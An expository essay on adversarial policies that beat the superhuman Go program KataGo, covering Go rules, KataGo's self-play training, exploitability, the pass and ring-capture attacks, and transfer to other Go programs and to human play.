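# Adversarial Attacks on Superhuman Go Programs as Evidence of Heuristic Competence

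## Go, KataGo and the difference between a heuristic and a general concept

Go is a board game in which two players place black and white stones on a grid and compete to control the larger part of it. KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays far better than any human professional. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a trained opponent that beats KataGo in more than 97% of games but loses to amateurs.

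The opponent leads KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. People can learn the trick, and a novice can learn to defend against it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) conclude from this that the best Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn". This is a claim about what happens inside the programs, and it is stronger than saying that they lose these games. Judging it requires some knowledge of Go, an account of what KataGo computes, and a definition of "represent" under which evidence could count against the claim.

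### The Go that the attacks turn on

Black plays first and the players then alternate. On each turn a player puts one stone on an empty point of a 19-by-19 grid, or passes. Stones never move once placed, but captured stones are removed from the board. Two points are adjacent if they are one horizontal or vertical step apart.

Stones of one colour that connect through adjacent points form a chain. The empty points next to a chain are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy chain captures the chain and removes all its stones. *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained*, a teaching text from the University of Alberta, treats the liberties of a chain as a set of points, so an empty point that touches two stones of the same chain counts once.

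With columns named by letters and rows by numbers, three white stones on C3, D3 and D4 form a chain with a bend in it. C3 touches the empty points B3, C2 and C4, D3 touches D2 and E3, and D4 touches C4, D5 and E4. Adding these up stone by stone gives eight, but C4 appears twice, so the chain has seven liberties. If Black occupies all of them except C4, the chain is in atari, meaning it has one liberty left. Black can then capture all three stones by playing C4. If White plays there first, the new stone joins the chain and adds two liberties, B4 and C5, so the chain survives for the moment.

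Most rule sets forbid a move that leaves the player's own chain without liberties, unless the move captures something. This rule gives rise to the idea of an eye, a space that one player's stones enclose. If a group has a single one-point eye, the opponent can fill every outside liberty, then play into the eye and capture the group. A group with two separate eyes is safe, or "alive", because an opposing stone in either eye would have no liberties and would capture nothing while the group still had the other eye. Under the stricter definition in KataGo's rules document (2021), a chain is "pass-alive" if the opponent could not capture it even with any number of moves in a row.

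"Group" is a looser term than "chain". Bläser and Czerner (2026), in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History*, use it for stones that are conceptually connected but not necessarily directly connected. Two diagonally neighboring stones are the simplest case, because if the opponent takes one of the two points that would join them, their owner can take the other. The stones of a group live or die together.

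Sometimes two neighbouring groups of opposite colours both lack two eyes and neither can escape. Each can then live only by capturing the other, and the result is a capturing race. In the plainest race, with no eyes and no liberties in common, the players just count. With four liberties each, whoever moves first wins. With five against four, the side with five wins whoever moves. Liberties that touch both groups complicate the sum, since filling one hurts both sides. Nakamura (2009), in *Counting liberties in Go capturing races*, quotes a formula by Martin Müller for simple races of this sort. Let Δ be the number of unshared liberties of the side that moves first, the attacker, minus the number of the defender's, and let S be the number of shared ones. The attacker wins if

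$$\Delta \ge F, \qquad F = \begin{cases} S & \text{if } S = 0 \text{ or the defender has an eye,}\\ S-1 & \text{if } S > 0 \text{ and the defender has no eye.}\end{cases}$$

Liberty counts can be high. One of Nakamura's whole-board problems depends on a count of 22 liberties against 21, so a player who miscounts by one would misjudge the game.

Go needs a rule against repetition because, in a position called a ko, the players could otherwise take turns capturing a single stone forever. The basic ko rule forbids the immediate recapture, so the player must first play elsewhere, preferably making a threat that the opponent must answer. A superko rule goes further and forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

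The game ends when both players pass in succession. Under area scoring, a player's score is the number of that player's stones on the board plus the empty points that only those stones enclose. White usually gets a few extra points, the komi, for moving second. Programs mostly use a version of these rules that John Tromp and Bill Taylor set out in ten short rules in *The game of Go*. Human players agree at the end which stones are doomed and remove them. The unmodified Tromp-Taylor rules score the board as it stands, so a doomed stone still counts until the opponent captures it. KataGo's training games used a modified version in which players don't have to capture stones inside pass-alive territory.

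### Policy, value, search and self-play

Poor judgement held Go programs back for decades. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, records that no scientist managed to write successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn theirs, first from databases of human games and later from games against themselves. KataGo follows a method named after DeepMind's AlphaZero, the subject of *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

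KataGo is built around a neural network that takes in a position and produces two main outputs. The policy is a probability for each possible next move, and the value is an estimate of who will win.

The program uses the network in a lookahead called Monte Carlo tree search, which starts from the current position and grows a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. On each visit, the program walks down from the top of the tree, picking at each position the move that best combines good results on earlier visits with a high policy probability relative to how often the search has tried it. On the opponent's turns, it picks from the opponent's point of view. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position, runs the network on it once, and includes the new value in the average of every position along the path. After a set number of visits, the program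 plays the most visited move, or draws one at random with weights that favour the most visited moves.

The search mostly stops at unfinished positions and relies on the network's estimate there. The true result replaces the estimate only when a line reaches the end of the game.

Training closes the circle. The program plays against itself, choosing moves by search. For each recorded position it stores how the search spread its visits over the moves, π, and who eventually won, z. Training then adjusts the network so that its own policy, π̂, comes closer to the first and its value, ẑ, closer to the second. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, gives a quantity to minimise, which can be written as

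$$L = c_g \log\frac{1}{\hat z_w} \;+\; \sum_{m} \pi_m \log\frac{1}{\hat\pi_m} \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

Here ẑ_w is the probability the network assigned to the game's actual result, and m runs over the possible moves. The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result, the second penalises a policy that differs from what the search found, and the last keeps the network's parameters θ small. c_g and c are fixed weights. Since search usually finds better moves than the raw policy, training the policy to match the search improves it, which in turn improves the searches in the next round of games.

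KataGo started from random play and used no human games. In Wu's main run, it played 4.2 million games in 19 days on at most 28 GPUs. A quarter of the turns got a full search, of 600 visits at first and 1,000 later, and only those turns became training data. The other turns got a quick search, so the program finished more games and had more results for training its value estimates. To keep play from narrowing, the program mixed random noise into the policy at the root of the search tree, with a weight of one quarter. Even so, the network learned mostly about positions that came up in its own games.

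### What KataGo adds

Wu's design for KataGo uses a convolutional network, which holds a list of numbers for each point of the board. Each layer recomputes that list from the lists at the point itself and its immediate neighbours, so information moves only about one step per layer. To spread information faster, Wu added global pooling. In a few places, the network takes the average and maximum of some of its numbers over the whole board and adds a signal computed from them to every point. This would help in a ko fight, for example, where the outcome in one corner depends on threats in another. In two-day comparison runs, a version without global pooling needed about 1.6 times as much training to reach the same strength. But because every point receives the same signal, pooling can register that something is present somewhere on the board without tracing which stones belong to one chain.

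A second addition is the ownership output, which predicts which player will hold each point when the game ends. Wu added it to help the network learn where on the board mistakes were made. If a player loses because of one misjudged corner, the result alone does not identify that corner, but a map of final ownership does. KataGo does not choose its moves by this output, but people studying the program can use it to see which stones the network treats as alive or dead.

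Wu also gave the network some facts about Go that ordinary code works out beforehand, including facts about ladders. A ladder is a chase in which the attacker repeatedly puts a chain in atari, and each escape leaves the chain with too few liberties to get away. The outcome can depend on a single stone at the far side of the board. KataGo's code works out how the ladder ends, and the network's input marks the stones that a ladder can catch and the moves that would catch them.

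The network's inputs also include some information about liberties. The inputs that Wu lists mark stones whose chains have exactly one, two or three liberties, the low counts on which most immediate captures depend. These inputs don't distinguish a chain with four liberties from one with twenty, so the network has to work out larger counts from the arrangement of the stones. The design alone doesn't establish whether it learned to do this.

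### Two procedures that agree almost everywhere

From here on, "heuristic" means a procedure that gives right answers in positions common in training but not in every legal position. A general concept is a representation that tracks a property, such as the number of liberties of a chain, in every legal position.

Suppose one person believes that every year divisible by four is a leap year, while another knows the full rule, which excludes years divisible by 100 unless they are also divisible by 400. Both would answer correctly for every year from 1901 to 2099, so a perfect score on those 199 questions wouldn't show which rule either had learned. But the first person would wrongly call 1900 and 2100 leap years.

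Strong play in normal games is like the long quiz. Suppose a network's value output relies on something like "a large chain with a lot of friendly stones around it is safe". If nearly all the large chains in its training games survived, this heuristic would be right nearly all the time, and training would do little to replace it with a count. Millions more games of the same kind would not show which one the network uses. To find out, a researcher has to write down the exact property and the suspected heuristic, find legal positions where they disagree, and check which one the network's outputs follow. Pairs of positions that differ by a single stone are especially useful if that stone changes the property but leaves the board looking much the same.

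A single wrong answer is weak evidence that a player relies on a heuristic. A professional counting 21 liberties under time pressure may arrive at 20, but slips like that occur across different kinds of position, and a second count corrects them. A heuristic produces errors in one recognisable kind of position, and they recur each time it appears. The definitions also do not distinguish better heuristics from worse ones. A procedure might count the liberties of every ordinary chain correctly and fail only on rings. It would strictly be a heuristic, but a far better one than "large chains are safe".

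### The network alone and the network with search

"KataGo" can mean two players of very different strength, depending on how much the program searches. With one visit, it doesn't look ahead and plays straight from the policy. Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest network available when they ran their main experiments in 2022. Without search, they estimated its rating at about 2,738 on the scale of a site that ranks professionals, which is the level of a weak professional; the top human was rated 3,845. With 512 visits, they estimated it at about 4,500. They put the start of superhuman play at around 128 visits, and Tseng and colleagues put it at 64.

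The difference affects what a lost game can prove. The program as a whole applies the rules exactly, because ordinary code carries out each move in the search, removes captured stones and enforces superko. If the search follows a line as far as the capture of a ring, the network then evaluates a board without the ring, and telling who is ahead no longer requires a concept of rings. The program can therefore play the position correctly even if its network has only a heuristic.

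The network's errors can also mislead the search. The policy steers the search towards some moves and away from others, and the value scores the position where each line ends. If both are wrong about the same position, thousands of visits may go to lines in which the danger never comes up. A loss at 4,096 visits therefore shows that this much search could not correct the network's error. The error itself is easiest to see in the network's outputs at a single visit.

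## Strong play and exploitable play

A Go program can be extremely strong and still highly exploitable. Its strength is its record against ordinary opponents, the people and programs trying to play good Go. Its exploitability depends on how it does against the opponent most effective against it, which may be a program built to beat it that loses to everyone else.

### The best response to a fixed player

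Take a program v that has stopped learning, and count a win against it as +1 and a loss as −1. Let u(a, v) be the average result of an opponent a over many games, with colours drawn by lot. The exploitability of v is

$$E(v) = \max_a \, u(a, v) - u^*,$$

where the maximum runs over all possible opponents and u* is the value of the game, the average result when both sides play perfectly. An opponent that reaches the maximum is a best response. Drawing lots for colours favours neither side, so u* is 0, and a perfect player has an exploitability of 0. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it in the same way, as the best responder's gain averaged over the two seats.

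Nobody can compute this maximum for Go, which has about 10^170 decision points. Researchers have computed it for a two-player form of poker with about 10^14. In Go, they can instead train one opponent and count its wins. If it wins a share w of its games, its average result is 2w − 1, so E(v) is at least 2w − 1. For an opponent that wins 90% of its games, this means exploitability is at least 0.8, out of a possible 1. The true figure may be higher, since a better opponent may exist. For the same reason, a failed attack doesn't show that a program is safe.

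A strong program can still have a high value of E. If a program always answers the same position with the same move, and has lost one game as Black and one as White, an opponent could memorise the winner's moves in both and beat it every time. KataGo's play is partly random, which makes this kind of replay unreliable, but no program plays Go perfectly, and Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo had weak spots. It matters more how hard a weak spot is to find and what sort of opponent can use it.

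For this reason they tracked the computing power behind each attack as well as its win rate. Otherwise, training a copy of KataGo for longer than the original would count as an attack. Tseng and colleagues later defined a program's robustness as the least computing power needed to train an opponent that wins a given share of games against it without using more computing power per move. Repeating the program's own training would produce an equal opponent, which would win half the games, so reaching a 50% win rate can't require more computing power than training the program did. They also proposed a human standard, which a program fails if a person of ordinary skill, taking over from it at well-chosen moments, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result.

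A stronger program can even be easier to exploit. Timbers and colleagues trained two versions of AlphaZero that differed only in how the value output learned. The standard version won just 23.25% of its games against the variant. But when they trained an attacker against each version, it won about 20% of games against the standard version and about 40% against the stronger variant. These rates are lower bounds on exploitability because they partly reflect the weakness of the attack. When they raised the difficulty for their attacker in steps, its win rate rose to around 90%.

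### How strong KataGo is

The claim that KataGo is superhuman is based on ratings, and the rating of the 2022 network that Wang and colleagues mainly attacked is based on a chain of comparisons. The chain starts with ELF OpenGo, another open-source program, which won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals at 80,000 visits. Wang and colleagues assumed that ELF would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, which puts it about 400 points above the top human rating of 3,845. A later ELF network was about 150 points stronger, and the strongest network from KataGo's original paper was at least as strong as that one when both used 1,600 visits. This puts the older KataGo network at roughly 4,395 points when it uses 80,000 visits.

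The 2022 network without search won 27 of 3,200 games against the older network at 1,600 visits, which implies a rating gap of about 823 points. Increasing the older network's visits from 1,600 to 80,000 adds another 834 points. Subtracting both from the older network's rating of 4,395 at 80,000 visits gives the 2,738 mentioned earlier for the 2022 network without search. Based on games among KataGo networks, searching with 8 visits raises that estimate to 3,063, within the world's top 500.

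Some steps in this chain of comparisons are weak. Winning 20 out of 20 games shows only that the win rate is at least about 83%, at the usual 95% confidence, and adding rating differences assumes that ratings carry over from one pair of players to the next. As a check, Wang and colleagues looked at a public Go server, where a slightly weaker KataGo network without search ranked among players from the European top 100. That evidence is also imperfect, partly because people can play a bot many times and adapt to it while it stays the same.

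This team sets the threshold for superhuman play at 128 visits, while Tseng and colleagues set it at 64. The difference hardly matters for an attack that works at thousands of visits. Both thresholds matter for the pass attack described below, because it fails before KataGo reaches either one.

### Why self-play seemed likely to remove such weaknesses

Self-play already pits a program against a copy of itself that is trained to win. The copy should win games by exploiting any weakness that is easy to find, and the program should learn a defence from those losses.

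This hope has a mathematical basis. In one idealised form of self-play, each player repeatedly finds a best response to the average of everything the other has played so far. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this process converges on a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Each strategy in such a pair has an exploitability of 0. KataGo's training only roughly resembles this process, because it improves the network a little at a time and the program plays against its current self rather than an average over its whole past.

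Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference. A player that learns only to beat its latest self will move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its previous strategy each time without becoming harder to beat. This happens because the game is non-transitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Self-play is more reliable in a transitive game, where players can be ranked so that a higher-ranked player always beats a lower-ranked one.

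In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argued that games like Go become more transitive as skill rises. They also proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their construction, players use moves on one half of the board, while either could still win, to signal which strategy they are following. They then play out the result that a table assigns to that pair of strategies, and the table can be filled in to produce any cycle. Nobody trying to win would play this way, and the paper's hypothesis was that cycles are plentiful among weak and middling strategies but scarce among the strongest, hence the image of a spinning top.

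Data from nine games fitted that shape, as did more than 10,000 online games of Chinese chess that *JiangJun* (2023) used to compare players at different levels. But *JiangJun* also gives an example of non-transitivity among successive versions of an AlphaZero-style program.

### A cycle with KataGo in it

The adversaries that Wang and colleagues trained beat KataGo, a program that beats professionals, but lose to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat both of their main adversaries, winning overwhelmingly against the one that uses the pass attack and by 36.5 and 65.5 points against the one that captures rings. The team also put the ring-capturing adversary on a public server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and settled at around 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

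The adversary was at a disadvantage in these games because its search modeled the human as playing like KataGo. The researchers doubted that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, since their adversaries often failed even against other versions of KataGo.

The cycle fits badly with the formal model that Czarnecki and colleagues used for their results on training. The model sorts strategies into layers, so that every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. KataGo can't be in a higher layer than the adversary, because it loses to it. The same reasoning applied around the cycle puts all three players in one layer. That layer would include a 17-kyu bot, a novice and a program stronger than any professional, so a player's layer would no longer measure its skill.

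So for this pair, greater skill did not bring transitivity. The spinning top may still describe the players usually surveyed, because ordinary games include no opponent trained against a single program. Czarnecki and colleagues had themselves warned that training can settle on weak strategies that do no more than beat a given opponent, and they cited exploits that people had found in OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2.

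### Earlier attacks on fixed opponents

The idea of training against a frozen victim came from work on simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked programs that had learned two-player contests through self-play. In one contest, a humanoid runner tries to get past a humanoid blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time. The adversary won 86% of the time by staying on the ground in contorted positions that made the runner fall or lose its way. Training the adversary took less than 3% of the time steps used to train the victims.

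Strange behavior alone did not produce this effect, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time. When the researchers hid the opponent's position from the runner, it did worse against an ordinary blocker, losing 78% of its games instead of 47%, but better against the adversary, winning 99%. The adversary had therefore been winning because of what the runner saw.

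The robots played below human level, so their failures might have come from lack of skill. Timbers and colleagues attacked a stronger program, a faithful DeepMind reproduction of AlphaZero. Their attacker looked ahead with a tree search and used the victim's own policy to predict its replies. It first played a victim that searched 1 simulated line per move, then 10, and so on up to 800. In small games where an exact best response is known, the same method achieved at least 95% of the possible gain in most cases. Wang and colleagues report that in Go it won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 simulated lines per move.

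The victim, a reproduction of AlphaZero, had never played KataGo or a human, so Wang and colleagues estimated its rating through two weaker programs. They got 3,174, 3,419 or 3,813, depending on the program and settings they started from. Another estimate, based on AlphaGo's 2016 win over the Korean champion Lee Sedol, put it slightly above Lee. The victim was therefore at least at the level of a strong professional, and possibly superhuman. KataGo offered a clearer test because anyone could run it with as much search as they liked.

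### Training an opponent for one victim

Gleave and colleagues had let their adversary see only the victim's actions. Wang and colleagues also let theirs run KataGo's network on any position and read its outputs, but it could not see the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this kind of access. During games, the adversary could only place stones or pass.

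The adversary was a network of KataGo's type, but much smaller, with 6 blocks of layers to the victim's 40. It started from random weights and learned by playing against the frozen victim, a procedure the researchers called victim-play. It trained only on its own turns, so it didn't learn to imitate KataGo. At first such a network loses nearly every game, and it would learn very little from the results alone. But like KataGo, it has additional outputs, such as a forecast of who will own each point, which let it learn from lost games too.

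Ordinary search would be a poor guide here, because it assumes that both sides choose moves in the same way. The researchers changed it so that the two players' turns follow different rules. At a position x where the adversary is to move, the search goes to the move c with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here V̄(c) is the average value of the positions already explored after c, π̂(c) is the probability that the adversary's policy gives to c, S counts explored positions, and α sets how much the search favours moves it has rarely tried. When it is the victim's turn, the search draws a move at random from the victim's own policy. The averages and counts leave out unfinished positions where it is the victim's turn. The search therefore favours moves that work well against KataGo's likely replies, so a trap that any careful player would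 avoid can score highly.

This basic version models the victim as a KataGo that doesn't search, so it underestimates a victim that does. A refinement averages the victim's policy over rotations and reflections of the board, as KataGo does when it plays without search. A recursive version runs a full search for the victim at each of the victim's turns, which is more accurate but multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. A fourth version, which the researchers only proposed, would train a separate network to predict the victim's moves. They used the basic version for most of the work, with 600 visits per move.

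The remaining difficulty was that an untrained adversary would learn little from losing to KataGo at full strength. KataGo's developers publish old versions, so the adversary could start against an early one and move on to the next when it won more than half its games. In the attack on rings, the adversary went through eleven networks in this way. The researchers then let the last network search with 2 visits per move, then 4, and so on up to 131,072, requiring a 75% win rate at each of these steps.

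### The pass attack

The first adversary from this process won by getting KataGo to stop playing too soon. It secured one corner and left most of the rest of the board to KataGo, except for some scattered stones that a human would call doomed. KataGo passed while the adversary was ahead on the board as it stood. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and it won on the count.

Under the scoring rule, a few doomed stones can decide the result. An empty region counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones. Suppose White has walled off 60 connected empty points. If Black puts one stone among them and the other 59 remain connected, the region touches both colours, and White scores none of those 59 points until it captures the stone. The rules in these games removed stones automatically from pass-alive territory, but KataGo's walls were not yet pass-alive.

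This adversary won 99.9% of its games against the 2022 network playing without search. Training it took about 92,000 games and 20.4 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one day of work by one V100 graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the victim took at least 15,881 GPU-days, so the adversary needed at most 0.13% as much computation. Tseng and colleagues later raised the estimate to 21,681 GPU-days, which lowers the percentage to about 0.09%.

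In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247 and won the other three, in which it didn't pass. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and its predicted margin of victory averaged 134.5 points. It was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's own network predicted these results almost perfectly, so a network of this kind can evaluate such positions. Some earlier networks did even worse. One from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, playing without search, lost every game to a script that placed stones at random and passed when that would win.

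A small amount of search stopped the pass attack. With 8 visits for KataGo, the adversary's win rate dropped to about 15%. The recursive search brought it back to 88%, but at 16 visits the win rate was only 8% even with recursive search. From 32 visits on, the adversary could no longer exploit KataGo, so the pass attack never beat KataGo at a superhuman setting. Search probably helped because two passes end the game, so a search that tries a pass followed by a pass gets the true score instead of the network's estimate.

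### Is it a mistake about Go?

KataGo lost these games under the rules in use, but it would have won under human rules, because the players would have agreed to remove the doomed stones. Wang and colleagues had switched off KataGo's options for behaving like a polite human opponent, which some people had suspected of causing it to pass. The network receives the scoring rules as part of its input, and it had trained on the rules used in these games at least as often as on any other set. Wu estimated that they made up a few per cent of its training data, or perhaps 10 to 20% counting rule sets that differ only in details such as the ko rule.

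It is harder to say that the network misunderstood Go. Nothing in these results shows that it misjudged which stones could survive, and a lead of 134 points is plausible for a player who holds nearly everything outside one corner. It misjudged the score if both players pass now, which a short program can compute from the board. Its forecast looks more like the score after someone has captured the doomed stones. In most games that difference wouldn't matter, because a player has time to capture them before the end. This is a heuristic in the sense defined earlier, but it concerns when to stop and has little bearing on whether the network has a general concept of a living group.

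Wang and colleagues fixed the flaw by hand, barring KataGo from passing while it had a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games, which confirms that it had won because KataGo passed too early. The patched program remained about as strong as the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits.

The patch introduced a small weakness. In some positions, called seki, two opposing groups are side by side and whoever plays first between them loses stones, so the right move is to pass. In one such position, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, but the patch forced the program to move, so it lost its stones and would have lost the game by 25.5 points. Another adversary, trained from an early KataGo network, learned to set up such positions. It consistently beat the patched program but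 lost to the original.

The researchers kept the patch anyway. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, they wanted to force the adversary to find a more interesting attack. They trained a new adversary from scratch against the patched KataGo, and this one learned to capture ring-shaped groups of stones.

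## The attack on ring-shaped groups

The adversary that learned to beat the patched KataGo is far behind for most of the game. It lets KataGo take most of the board and gets it to build a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring and captures it. The ring is so large that KataGo can't make up the loss elsewhere.

### One game in stages

*Game analysis*, a page from FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team worked, goes through a typical game. The commentary is by Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and a strong amateur ranked 6 dan. The adversary plays White, and KataGo plays Black, searching with 1,600 visits per move, far above the superhuman threshold.

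White's first moves are poor. By move 9, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90%, and Pelrine agrees that a strong human would have a large advantage from there. At move 20, White starts a small square group in one quarter of the board, which a human would normally call dead. Elsewhere White plays close to the edge, mostly on the second and third lines, and Black comes to dominate the centre. Pelrine suspects that this helps White later, because KataGo tends to ignore moves in an area where it is already strong.

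At move 74, White begins using its "dead" stones to help encircle Black's stones in the top left, a process that takes more than a hundred moves. Meanwhile, Black's stones extend around White's small group until they connect back to themselves, forming a cyclic group with White stones both inside and outside it.

Here a careful player would no longer assume that the inner group is dead. Its stones are dead only if Black can capture them, which requires the ring to survive. If the ring has neither two eyes nor a way out, it is in a capturing race, and White will win by filling the ring's liberties before Black captures any important stones.

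Up to move 189, KataGo, playing Black, can still save the ring and win by a huge margin. The commentary marks one point where a black stone would save it. Pelrine writes that such moves would be trivial for any human of KataGo's normal strength, and that someone who had played for a few months might find them. KataGo plays elsewhere at move 189, and after that nothing saves the ring. The game lasts another 109 moves, and White wins by 83.5 points.

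Pelrine examined ten games that the adversary lost, and in all ten the adversary had set up a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In six, KataGo broke through the encirclement by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting the ring to another of its groups. It may not have noticed the danger, since most of these moves were also ordinary ones for a player tidying up a won game. In the other four, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn with correct play, but let it escape. One cause was that the adversary's search modeled KataGo as a player that doesn't look ahead, so it sometimes didn't treat the capture as urgent.

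### Win rates and cost

Wang and colleagues ran about a thousand games in each of four conditions. In the table, "patch" refers to the rule that stops KataGo from passing too early.

| The 2022 network | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Patched, no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Unpatched, no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched, 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched, 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |

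With this many games, sampling error is about one percentage point either way. The adversary did at least as well against the unpatched network, so the patch did not create the weakness. Simple scripts that played random moves, played along the edge or copied KataGo's moves across the diagonal almost never beat the patched network. The adversary still won most of its games when KataGo used ten million visits per move.

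The adversary wins and loses by large margins. In the sample games on FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* page against a victim using 4,096 visits, it wins by 47.5 to 133.5 points and loses twice, by 155.5 and 231.5 points. It wins by capturing the ring, and if it fails to, it has given away nearly everything for nothing. It builds rings only on boards of at least 12 by 12, and it wins only on those sizes.

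Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days. This was 14% of the team's estimate of the compute used to train the victim, or about 10% of a higher estimate that Tseng and colleagues made later. Most of the adversary's compute went into the late stages of training, when the victim was searching heavily, so the adversary played only about a million games, under 2% of KataGo's total. An earlier version, trained for 1,206 GPU-days, won 94% of games against the patched network at 4,096 visits.

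This attack took far more compute to train than the pass attack, and for a while the team doubted that it would work. In the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave recalls that they considered cancelling the run but let it continue because they had idle processors. The win rate jumped a few days later.

The team's expert sampled games from throughout the adversary's training and saw no consistent strategy in the early ones. Around 220 million training steps, the adversary was luring KataGo into building a large group with few liberties, among many kos and many single stones in atari. KataGo would then fill one of the group's last two liberties to keep it connected, and the adversary would capture the whole group on the next move. Only some of these groups were rings. This method beat KataGo without search but almost never beat it at 4,096 visits, where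 search easily finds a capture one move away. From about 270 million steps the adversary mostly used rings, and towards the end of training, at around 500 million, it learned to set up captures that became unavoidable several moves before they happened.

### What KataGo forecasts while it is losing

In most of the games it loses, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until very late. The estimate often drops sharply just one move before the capture.

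Wang and colleagues measured this over whole games with KataGo at 4,096 visits. At each turn they took the probability p that KataGo gave to the game's eventual result and computed a penalty of −ln p. The penalty is 0.69 for a 50% forecast, whichever side wins, and 4.6 for a player that forecasts a 99% chance of winning and then loses. In games that the adversary won, KataGo's average penalty was high for most of the game and fell to near its level in ordinary self-play only about 40 to 50 moves from the end. Play continues after the capture, so part of that late accuracy comes from forecasts made when the loss was already on the board.

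The forecast can swing several times before the adversary captures the ring. In another game on FAR AI's site, with KataGo playing White at 4,096 visits, a ko fight affected whether the ring would survive. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was 91% at move 248, under 1% at move 250, above 99% at move 254, below 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268 and below 1% at move 272. The adversary captured the ring at move 273 and won by 140.5 points.

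Some of those swings may have been justified, because both players can blunder in a ko fight and the adversary blunders often. But the adversary's forecasts changed much more slowly and were less confident. The adversary uses a small network similar to KataGo's, trained largely on games like these, so a network of this general kind can at least learn to make less confident forecasts about them.

### Against people and other programs

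The adversary is much less successful against people, and ranked at only about 17 kyu. Outsiders could check this contrast during its month on KGS, a public Go server, where it beat other people's bots in ordinary games but lost to novices.

Other programs provide a better test of whether the flaw is peculiar to KataGo. The team played the adversary, without retraining it, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two open-source programs that learned from their own self-play. According to FAR AI's *Transfer* page, Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF up to 80,000. At these settings, both programs usually beat the 2022 KataGo network at 128 visits, so they are probably superhuman. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF (3.5%).

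These rates look low until they are turned into ratings. On the usual scale, a player who wins a share p of games against an opponent is

$$d = 400 \log_{10}\frac{1-p}{p}$$

points weaker. For 5 wins in 142 games, d is about 575. The chain of comparisons in the previous section put ELF at around 4,395 points at this level of search, so by this measure the adversary would be rated about 3,820, just below the best human at 3,845. Five wins is a small sample, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%, but even 1% would imply a strong professional.

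A real 17-kyu player would do incomparably worse. The European Go Federation uses a rating system in which player A beats player B with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{3300-G_A}{3300-G_B}\right)^{7}},$$

where G_A and G_B are their ratings. On that scale 17 kyu is about 400 points, and the top European professional had 2,830 when the team wrote. The formula gives the 17-kyu player one win in about 340,000 games, and ELF is much stronger than that professional. Nobody should trust a rating formula across such a gap, but the adversary won about one game in 28. General skill can't explain that, and it won those games by capturing rings.

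One reason the adversary didn't win more often against ELF and Leela Zero is that its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it repeatedly failed to anticipate theirs. David Wu, KataGo's creator, gives a further reason in the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. While the adversary sets up a ring, many ordinary moves would wreck the plan, even if the opponent doesn't detect the danger. The adversary had learned which of those moves KataGo tends not to play, and left them available. Another program with the same weakness but different move preferences may play one by accident. Wu also saw the adversary reach winning positions and then lose them several times in a game, apparently because KataGo so rarely punished its mistakes.

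On Wu's account, the low transfer rates reflect the adversary's narrow training, and the other programs may misjudge rings as badly as KataGo does. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023), Wu reports testing Leela Zero, ELF and, as far as Wu remembers, MiniGo in 2020 or 2021, before the attack, and finding the same misjudgements in all of them. In another thread, *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu calls the adversary the first automated player to aim for such positions. Wang and colleagues did not know about the weakness until their adversary found it.

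A video on the Chinese site Bilibili then showed Golaxy and FineArt, two strong Chinese programs, misjudging test positions that contained rings. Test positions are weaker evidence than games, because someone sets them up and a program might never let them arise in play. According to Wang and colleagues, people have since used the attack in games against FineArt and another program, Sai. FAR AI's *Vision transformer* page also lists Golaxy among the programs the attack works against.

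### Pelrine's games

Pelrine learned the attack by studying the adversary's game records and then played it without computer help. The main opponent was JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was then the strongest bot available on KGS and had no connection to the team. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. In the other game, according to FAR AI's *Human games* page, the capture also succeeded, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Fifteen games are too few to determine the win rate precisely. The true rate could be as low as 70%, but that would have been just as unexpected for a human playing this bot.

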